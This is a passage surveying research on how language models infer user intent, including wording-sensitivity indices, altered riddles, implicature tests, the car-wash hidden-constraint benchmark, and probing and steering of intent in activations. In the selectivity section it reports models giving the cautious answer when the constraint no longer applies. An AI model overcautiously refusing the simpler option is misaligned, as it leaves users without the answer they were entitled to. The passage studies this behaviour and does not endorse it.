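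$$\mathrm{MU} = \mathrm{E}_I\big[\mathrm{E}_{p \mid I}[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]\big]$$

*Intent sensitivity* (IS) is the share of variation in replies that comes from differences in what users want. *Articulation sensitivity* (AS) is the share that comes from differences in how they word the same request, and *model uncertainty* (MU) is the variation that remains when the model answers an identical prompt several times.

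Suppose a model estimates how many minutes a beginner needs to run three miles or four. Its replies average 30 minutes for three miles and 40 for four. Each average is 5 minutes from the overall average of 35, so the variance due to intent is $5^2 = 25$. Each question has four wordings, whose average replies lie 3 below, 1 below, 1 above and 3 above the average for that distance, which adds a variance of 5. When the model answers one wording repeatedly, its replies lie 6 below, 2 below, 2 above and 6 above that wording's average, which adds 20. The total variance is 50, so IS is 25/50 = 0.5, AS is 5/50 = 0.1 and MU is 20/50 = 0.4.

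Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into an *intent comprehension index* (ICI). They first calculate the *meaningful variability share* (MVS), which leaves out the residual variation:

$$\mathrm{MVS} = \frac{\mathrm{IS}}{\mathrm{IS} + \mathrm{AS}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ICI} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{MVS} \cdot \mathrm{IS}}{\mathrm{MVS} + \mathrm{IS}}$$

For the running questions, MVS is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and ICI is 0.625. The index is high only when replies depend much more on intent than on wording and intent accounts for much of the overall variation.

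The index penalises sensitivity to wording only mildly. Because the three shares add up to one, the formula simplifies to $\mathrm{ICI} = \mathrm{IS}/(1 - \mathrm{MU}/2)$. With IS at 0.5, a model whose replies don't depend on wording at all scores 0.67, and one whose replies depend on wording as much as on intent still scores 0.5. AS is therefore a better measure of sensitivity to wording.

### What five models' replies varied with

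GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for the experiment, 24 in each of five areas: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question asked for an estimate and had one blank, which GPT-4.1 filled in 12 ways to make 12 intents. To vary the wording, it translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and checked that the meaning had not changed. The experimenters then kept the 10 most varied versions. Two people compared 200 of the paraphrases with their originals. One judged that 95% preserved the intent, and the other 91%.

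Five models answered each version 25 times: three Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, and two Gemma models from Google, with 12 and 27 billion. This produced about 1.77 million usable replies. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two small Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models. On average over all five, wording accounted for about 16%. The results for single questions differed enormously:

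| Question | Model | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at different times | Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Average daily waiting time, for different services | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours a city's social planning department spends on different activities | Gemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In the last case, some wordings of a question about event coordination produced estimates of around 40 hours a month, while others produced estimates of 60 to 80, or over 100. A user who asked only once could not have known how much her phrasing affected the estimate.

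The larger models were also more sensitive to wording than the small ones, whose replies varied so much at random that neither intent nor wording could explain much of the variation. The small models' lower sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that they understood better, but the larger models' greater attention to a prompt does include attention to features that shouldn't matter. Kunievsky and Evans cite an earlier experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, in which changes to punctuation, spacing and capital letters alone moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

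A smaller experiment on bank lending shows why this could be unfair. The same five models decided whether to approve loans for 12 imaginary applicants and rated their credit risk, again with 10 wordings of the instructions. The two Gemma models responded mostly to the applicants' circumstances. Llama 70B responded to them too, but some wordings also shifted its decisions about the same applicant. If users' phrasing has a similar effect, a native speaker and somebody writing in a second language could get different answers even when they want the same thing.

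### A consistent reply can still be wrong

If a model took every question about running to be about walking, its averages might be 60 and 80 minutes instead of 30 and 40. If the rest of the variation stayed the same, IS would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the index from 0.625 to 0.87, although every runner would get a useless answer. A model could even meet the two original conditions by answering every request for salt with "Yes, I can pass the salt" and every request to open a window with "Yes, I can open the window".

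Kunievsky and Evans accept that consistent but false answers pass, because a model can understand a question without having the facts to answer it. For example, a model whose economic data is all from 2020 will give outdated figures when asked about 2023. If it gives the same figures however the question is worded, it has probably understood the question. That's fair, but the measure can't distinguish this model from one that misunderstands everybody in the same way. Kunievsky and Evans suggest also applying the split to whether each reply is correct, which would show whether a model's mistakes depend on the wording. But a model that is always wrong would still have no variation to split.

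Their notion of intent is also narrower than a user's purpose, since it covers only what she wants the model to say. If one person asks whether a coin will land heads and another asks whether a random number is positive, they have the same intent as long as both want a 1 or a 0 with equal chances. Likewise, people who need a pharmacy for different reasons may want the same address. This definition is sensible for judging replies, but a high score is no evidence that a model has taken the user's reasons for asking into account.

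In the experiment, every change of intent was also a change in the words that filled the blank, so a sceptic can say that "three miles" and "four miles" just have different usual continuations. The larger models responded more to a few words that changed the intent than to a thorough rewording that preserved it, which counts against the crudest version of that view. But the experiment didn't test whether a model can notice a purpose that the message leaves unstated.

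The choice of intents also affects the score. If the running questions had been about three miles and ten miles, with average answers of 30 and 100 minutes, IS would have been 0.98, even if the model were just as sensitive to wording and just as erratic. The shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they don't measure how well a model understands people in general.

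Another problem for the consistency condition is that wording can be evidence of what someone wants. Clark's merchants could tell from a question's phrasing how seriously the caller intended its literal meaning. A person who asks about "myocardial infarction" is more likely to be a doctor than one who asks about "heart attacks", and may want a more technical answer. Estimates of running times suit the experiment because phrasing shouldn't affect them much.

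Descriptions that look like paraphrases can contain different information. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tested how Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 weighs a description of where an average probably lies against a few examples. With four examples, an ideal calculation gave one such description a weight of 0.20. The model gave it 0.72 when the description expressed the uncertainty with "give or take", and 0.93 when it used only the sign "±". When the description instead called the average an earlier estimate with a "standard error", nearly all the replies that included reasoning came close to the ideal calculation. These wordings differ in more than style, because "give or take" doesn't specify exactly what the number after it measures. The model was still far too confident in the vaguer descriptions, but it had less information to go on.

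### When a probable answer displaces the right one

Some tasks have one right answer, regardless of how often people write it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used such tasks to look for traces of pretraining in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system's origins affect how it handles later uses, much as people get back pain partly because the human spine evolved from that of four-legged animals. They therefore expected a model that learned to predict internet text to do better when the right answer is probable text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task.

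One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Ku and colleagues describe an even simpler task, counting the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

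Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how this can happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{coded message}) \propto P(\text{coded message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. When a decoder can't determine some letters with certainty, its answer depends partly on the second factor. If its partial decoding fits the correct sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common, the wrong sentence comes out ten times more probable.

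How common the task was also mattered. Ciphers can separate how common a task is from how hard it is. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence saying that something was not exactly planned from the beginning when the cipher moved each letter 13 places, but when the shift was 12, it replied, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that models have seen many examples of a shift of 13 because people often use it in internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

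The apocalypse reply shows that a model can interpret a request correctly and its output can still shift towards a more usual reply. The prompt spelled out what to do, and a decoded sentence is the right kind of answer, so the reply doesn't show that GPT-4 misunderstood the request. This would matter most to a user who asks for a variation on something that people nearly always do the same way.

Training for reasoning greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it was nearly as good at rare tasks as at common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of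 words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. On harder versions, a difference between rare and common tasks reappeared. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote more reasoning for improbable answers, so part of the effect now appeared in the amount of reasoning instead of in accuracy.

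### Puzzles without the trick

Newer experiments test whether familiar wording can make a model answer a question that nobody asked. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last day to Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing left to solve. They made 30 pairs of this kind and gave them to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

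The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but 50.7% of the altered ones, while people answered 50.5% and 80.5% correctly. In nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided this mistake, but each of the other models made it more than a third of the time. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for assistants that use it.

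Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the content called for a trick, whether or not their answers were rational. The answers might be defended on Gricean grounds, because it is strange to describe an ordinary event and ask how it is possible, and a cooperative listener might suppose that the speaker has misremembered a riddle. But a helpful listener who suspected this would say so. The researchers also counted an inventive answer as correct if it solved the altered problem, so the errors were answers that didn't fit the question.

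The strongest evidence that the models were recalling answers came from a memory test. The experimenters gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. The comparison with people is weaker, because the experimenters excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. People who know a riddle by heart might make the models' mistake more often than these participants did. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Models mostly kept the same reasoning after the puzzle had changed.

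Familiar content can also affect how a model reads a sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested three models on pairs of sentences with the same grammar, such as one about a cat that a dog chased and one about a waiter that a mailman seated, by asking who had done what. Without extended reasoning, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences when the grammar was simple. As more clauses were nested inside each other, accuracy fell for both but fell further for the implausible sentences, with an average gap of more than 9 percentage points at the highest complexity. Extended reasoning raised accuracy, although in their written reasoning the models still sometimes chose a plausible reading over the literal one. A user who describes an unusual situation in a complicated sentence may therefore get an answer about a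 more usual one.

### What people leave unsaid

Implicature gives a more direct test of whether a model can work out what someone means from their words. If one person asks "Are you coming for a run?" and another replies "My ankle is still swollen", the second person means no without saying so. In 2022, Laura Ruis and colleagues turned a collection of such exchanges into a test in which a model must decide whether the reply means yes or no. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) lists their work among studies in which models often struggled with unspoken conventions.

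*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) used the same format with 718 exchanges in English and 718 in Mandarin. Guessing would score about 50%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 86% in English and 89% in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66% in English, below a much smaller Qwen model. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

Models seem to do better on short scenarios that researchers write for a test than on dialogue from elsewhere. Cao and colleagues also tested humour, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims, using both examples written for the test and scenes from television comedies. The eight models averaged about 65% on the written English examples and 50% on the scenes. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 99% on the examples and 87% on the scenes. The models chose a literal reading of the comedy dialogue more often than people did. Asking them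 to think about the speaker's mental state made literal readings a smaller share of their errors, while asking them to reason step by step slightly increased that share. The models may therefore make some of these mistakes because they don't consider the speaker's intention, even when they could have worked it out.

Arai and Ren reversed the paraphrase experiment by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming. When a teaching assistant says it after discovering that he set the wrong assignment, it expresses regret. The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the wrong ones would suit the same question in other situations. A model that relied only on the wording would pick the same interpretation every time.

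On 400 difficult examples, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models with 67%, and most of the others scored around 60%. Guessing would give 20%, so the situation clearly affected the models' choices. The gap between models and people is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the examples. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, and then favoured ones on which models and people had tended to disagree.

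Many of the models' errors came from reading too much into a question. In one example, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. In another, an older sibling offers to carry some shopping, and a model took the offer as an insult. Models can therefore err by overinterpreting as well as by being too literal, and a test that rewards finding hidden meanings could miss the overinterpretation.

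Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested models on replies without words. In one example, a person asks for help moving house at the weekend, and the other replies only with "...". In others, the reply is an emoji or a described gesture, such as pointing to a broken laptop. People chose the right interpretation 91% of the time. The best model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 76%, while o3 scored 73% and GPT-4o only 46%. Most of the 15 models had scored close to the human level when the replies were in words. Silence was the hardest kind of reply to interpret, with an average score of 45%.

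A model that had learned only which words usually accompany a refusal would have trouble here, because silence contains no words to match. But the low scores may exaggerate how much the models missed. One of the wrong options for the silent reply is that one person is asking a question and the other is not responding, which is true. A model could choose this option because it missed the refusal, or because it misjudged what kind of answer the experimenters wanted. When Eo and Lim included a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did substantially better. The examples didn't show what any new silence meant, so the models must already have had some of the needed ability.

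## The car-wash question and unstated conditions

A request can depend on something that nobody says or even means to convey. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that on 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question he had put to four chat assistants: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

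The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so a reply based on the owner's purpose has to take this into account. This requirement is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that the user's goal imposes. The owner isn't hinting at anything, unlike the person who mentions a swollen ankle to turn down a run. The wording of her question wrongly suggests that she should walk, because people who ask whether to walk 50 metres normally should.

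### What 53 models and 10,000 people answered

The question spread quickly, and within days Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested it on 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. In the first run, in February 2026, 42 models answered "walk" and 11 answered "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times. Only five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

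Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the point that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Some right answers were no better reasoned. The first response from Perplexity's model Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them uses energy. All ten later runs gave the same argument but recommended walking.

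Opper also had another company put the question to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% said drive, which is surprisingly low for a question that is supposed to be obvious. Only seven of the models did better over ten runs. People chose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard. Nobody asked them to explain their choice, so we don't know how many of the rest overlooked the car and how many imagined it was already at the car wash.

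### Taking the condition away

Sonar's first answer was right by accident. Li and colleagues describe a more ordinary way for a model to be right by accident. It might have learned that driving is the safe answer whenever somebody asks whether to walk or drive. It would then pass all ten runs of Opper's test without taking into account where the car had to be.

To test whether a model considers the user's purpose, one can change the errand. Suppose she is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. She doesn't need the car, and the car wash is only 50 metres away, so she may as well walk. A model that considers her purpose will now recommend walking, while one that always prefers driving will still tell her to drive.

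Li and colleagues turn this into a measure called *selectivity*:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the constrained option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses that option when the experimenters have removed the condition. A model that always gives the right answer has a selectivity of $1 - 0 = 1$. A model that always says drive has a selectivity of $1 - 1 = 0$, and one that always says walk also has $0 - 0 = 0$. On Opper's test, the model that always says drive would have received full marks and the one that always says walk would have received none.

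### Changing only the distance

For their first experiment, Li and colleagues used seven models with public weights, which let them calculate the probability of each answer directly. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a trip for coffee at the same distances. For each distance $d$ they calculated a score:

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

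A positive score means the model favors walking. For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there no matter how close the car wash is.

In six of the seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score for coffee was 8.4, which makes walking about 4,400 times as probable as driving. Its score for the car wash was 4.9, so the need to bring the car reduced this to about 130 times, but the model still favoured walking. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

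So the condition did affect the models' answers. It counted as one reason for driving, but at short distances the reason for walking outweighed it.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave driving to the car wash a higher probability than walking at every distance. But its car-wash curve also sloped like its coffee curve. At 10 metres, walking for coffee was only about 2.5 times as probable as driving, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change the answer. In Opper's test, which required a reason, the same model's answer was "drive" in one of ten runs.

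A long distance is a further reason to drive, so a slope isn't a mistake in itself. Weighing reasons against each other can also work. When Li and colleagues varied how far somebody had to carry a large purchase, four of six models chose the sensible option at every distance. Weighing gives wrong answers when something in the message outweighs the reasons for the right one. The models also wrote nothing before answering, so these scores don't reflect any written reasoning.

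### From one question to a hundred pairs

Li and colleagues then wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices and gave them to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint conflicted with an attractive option, such as the nearest or cheapest one. The models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time, but only 61.5% when something, like the car, had to be present at the destination. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that differed in how strongly they suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy was 84.3% on the weakest version and 70.0% on the strongest, which is consistent with the distance experiment.

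The 500 prompts included versions without the constraint, but many of those changed much more than the constraint, and the two versions differed in length by ten words on average. For a stricter test, CORE-100, the researchers built 100 pairs that differ as little as possible. In one pair, "couch", which is too heavy to carry, is replaced with "lamp", which a person can easily carry. Five people judged each version, and no one saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

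Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. These are some of the results:

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in every trial where the constraint applied, which would give it a perfect score and first place on an ordinary test. But it also chose the constrained option in 18% of trials where the constraint no longer applied, which lowers its selectivity to 0.82 and ranks it fourth of the ten models. Its usual answer changed as it should in 81 of the pairs. In the other 19 it gave the cautious answer both times, so its right answers there are no evidence that it noticed the constraint. Still, a model that always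 gave the cautious answer would have scored zero, and most of Opus 4.6's right answers did depend on the constraint.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, but by far too little to show that it does better than people. The human score is also inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

The two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash means going home for the car. Someone who wants advice might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, to DeepSeek R1, which has higher selectivity but missed a few. Selectivity measures whether a model's answer depends on the constraint, and a cautious model can be useful without scoring well on it.

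The two mistakes also occur in different places. This table gives averages over the 14 models in the 500-prompt test and the ten in the July 2026 test:

| What the constraint concerns | Example | Right in the 500-prompt test | $p_A$ in the pairs | $p_R$ in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
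| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Models were unnecessarily cautious about as often for every type of constraint, but the constraints they missed were mostly of the car-wash type. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in only 47% of trials of that type, compared with 100% for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said to drive 46% of the time on average. The viral question therefore exposed a real but fairly narrow weakness.

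Grading can also distort such results. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that constraint no longer applied. When it wasn't told the constraint, it agreed with the answer key every time.

### Prompts that seem to help

Several people have tried to fix the car-wash answer by changing the instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. It did so 30% of the time when given details about the user's car and where it was parked, and 85% of the time when instead told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. This suggests that the model had the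 information it needed but failed to connect it with the goal.

The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up from March 2026, tested the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials, and every reply mentioned that the car had to be there. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

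Neither study included an errand for which the user should walk, so a prompt that made a model tell everybody to drive would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on four models with their pairs, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With DeepSeek R1, this prompt lowered selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because $p_R$ rose by 0.31 while $p_A$ stayed almost unchanged. Tests limited to cases where the constraint applied would not have shown this drop.

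Stating the constraint works better. Models that tended to miss constraints improved by up to 16 percentage points more when told that the couch was far too heavy to carry than when told that it had a light grey cover, so they could use the fact once the prompt included it.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found something similar with requests that can't succeed, such as one that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. They surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. In July 2026 the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the flaw and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of 1,145 requests, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still went along with the request 44% of the time. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models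 answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

The low scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had got wrong. Every request also contained a flaw, so the test couldn't penalise a model for finding flaws in sensible requests. But the follow-up questions make ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of these mistakes. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used probes and interventions to look for the missing constraint in two models' activations.

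### Whether it is a trick question

A cooperative listener might find the car-wash question odd, because someone who needed to bring a car to the car wash would have no reason to ask whether to walk. Perhaps the car is already there, or the user has a second one. If the car is already there, "walk" is a good answer.

This could explain some of the 28.5% of people who said "walk", but it doesn't explain the models' answers very well. The reasons they gave Opper were about fuel and short distances, not about where the car was. The distance experiment is better evidence against this explanation. A model that assumed the car was already at the car wash should have answered "walk" at 3 kilometres too, since there would be no car at home to drive. But all six models that preferred walking at short range had switched to driving by that distance.

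The objection does show that the original question is a poor test item. A car-wash scenario in the 500-prompt test has the same identifier as a candidate that Li and colleagues dropped from their 100 pairs because it failed the raters' checks even after a rewrite. People agreed on the scenarios that survived and rated the versions with a constraint at about 4 out of 5 for naturalness. Models still missed constraints of the car-wash type in 27% of trials on those scenarios.

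Wrong answers to other questions with the same structure are harder to explain away. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car, and whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. A person returning a rental car still has it. In March 2026, eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 40% on the five questions of this type, although the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% on the full set of 100 brainteasers. Extended thinking added only about three percentage points overall.

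Tang describes these questions as trivially easy for people but didn't formally test anyone on them. Given the result with 10,000 people, it is risky to assume they are easy.

### People match patterns too

If soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people often say warmer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave questions like this to 142 people and 46 language models. People were right 71% of the time, and most models made similar mistakes. Irrelevant details greatly affected people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% answered correctly, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again, so they weren't simply guessing or distracted.

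The researchers then identified components inside one of Google's Gemma models that responded to irrelevant content, such as whether a question was about a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to the relevant relation, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They don't claim that either lacks more abstract knowledge, and they couldn't run the same experiment on people.

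This weakens one argument that sceptics draw from the car-wash question. If answering from a familiar pattern showed that a model never really reasons, the stew example would show the same about people. The comparison doesn't make "walk" a good answer, though, and people aren't equally prone to every mistake. On Li and colleagues' pairs, the raters nearly always changed their choices when the constraint changed.

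The soup mistake may also differ in kind from the car-wash mistake. People who hear about soup and then a stove naturally assume that Ali wants to heat the soup, since there seems to be no other reason to mention the stove. If that assumption misled people, they inferred a purpose and let it override a stated fact. The models that recommended walking to the car wash were given the purpose in the first sentence.

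The strongest models in the study did better than people. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek R1 90%, and their mistakes were less like people's. But on the car-wash question, GPT-5.2 was one of the 33 models that never answered "drive" in Opper's ten runs. So a model that does well on one set of everyday questions can still get another everyday question wrong.

### Newer models and a famous question

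Newer models mostly answer the car-wash question correctly. Opper has since asked four of them a version of it in an undated poll, and all four (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) said drive. Some other models still failed. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 said walk and 12 said drive.

The new successes are hard to interpret because the question and its answer have been widely available online since February 2026. Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". In another undated Opper poll, one reply cited published results of the test and mentioned that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass it. A model that recognises the puzzle can give the right answer, and even the right explanation, without being any better at noticing constraints in other requests.

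It may also have improved in general. The July 2026 pairs are some evidence of this, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in every trial on constraints of the car-wash type, across 16 different scenarios. Paired questions are also harder to pass by memory, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" would give the same answer to someone going to the car wash for a gift card. The polls of newer models asked only about washing the car.

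## Whether the user's intent is represented inside the model and used

A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash may not have represented the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have represented that fact and still based its answer on the short distance. The reply is the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires examining the model's activations. In 2026, several researchers did this using probes and interventions aimed at what users want.

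### The birdhouse messages

Some people who show a chatbot something they have made want criticism, and others want appreciation. In *They Infer What You Meant*, a study from July 2026, the independent researcher Alex Kwon wrote messages of both kinds for each of 60 objects. In one pair, the first sender is proud of what he has made and the second asks for blunt criticism, but both messages end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

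Kwon gave 120 such messages to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. The test then had three steps:

1. Each wish came in eight wordings. A probe learned to tell the two wishes apart from seven pairs of wordings.
2. The probe then had to classify messages that used the eighth pair, which it had never encountered. Each pair took a turn as the test.
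3. A second classifier, which only counted the words in each message, went through the same training and testing.

The word counter was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. In an easier test, with the same wordings in training and testing, it was right 100% of the time even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the stricter test suggests that the model needs several layers to compute what the sender wants.

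A word counter is easy to beat, though, because it can't connect "flaws" with "weak points", while a language model's activations reflect such similarities in meaning. A probe could therefore succeed on new wordings because the model understood the words, even if the model inferred nothing that the sender left out. Messages that ask for criticism also contain an instruction, and the probe might have detected only that. When Kwon gave both kinds of message an instruction, such as a plea to just celebrate, probes on four models were still right about 90 to 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the word counter.

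The harder test used messages that never said what the sender wanted. A sender who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for her mother probably wants appreciation, while one who is putting it in her portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Across six models, the probes identified the intent 87 to 95% of the time. The word counter did so 65% of the time, so the wording alone partly revealed the intent.

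Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios. To check whether the probe was only detecting warmth, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intents, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It was right 83% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%. Warmth can't explain the whole result, but at least in Llama, much of what the probe learned didn't carry over to the neutral messages.

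Versions of the same two models that had only been pretrained did almost as well on the original messages, at 99%, so post-training did not have to create the information that the probe found. This fits Andreas's argument that predicting text teaches a model about the people who write it.

### Feedback that nobody asked for

The probe could identify every sender's wish from Qwen2.5-3B's activations, but the model simply acknowledged the achievement in only 65% of its replies to people who wanted recognition. In the rest it offered feedback. One reply, to a sender who had mentioned a short story, included the words "love to read your short story and provide feedback". Replies were classified automatically using a word list, and three people, including Kwon, largely agreed with the classifications on a sample of 60.

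Kwon concludes that the model represents the intent but fails to act on it. However, a probe can find information that no later part of the network responds to. Beckmann and Queloz describe two further conditions that philosophers have proposed for a genuine representation. It must help cause the relevant behaviour, and the system must use it in a way that explains the system's success.

An intervention can test the first condition. Kwon took the direction in the activations that best separated the two intents and added it while the model was replying, pushing towards recognition. Simple acknowledgements rose from 65% to 82% with a moderate push and to 98% with a stronger one. An even stronger push made the replies incoherent.

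The other models varied:

| Model | Acknowledged without offering feedback, by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe was perfect on all six models, but the last three show no clear gap between representing the intent and acting on it, because they already acknowledged most senders and steering made little difference. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, acknowledged 78% of senders by default. Kwon didn't steer it and tested nothing larger, and the leading assistants are closed to this kind of experiment.

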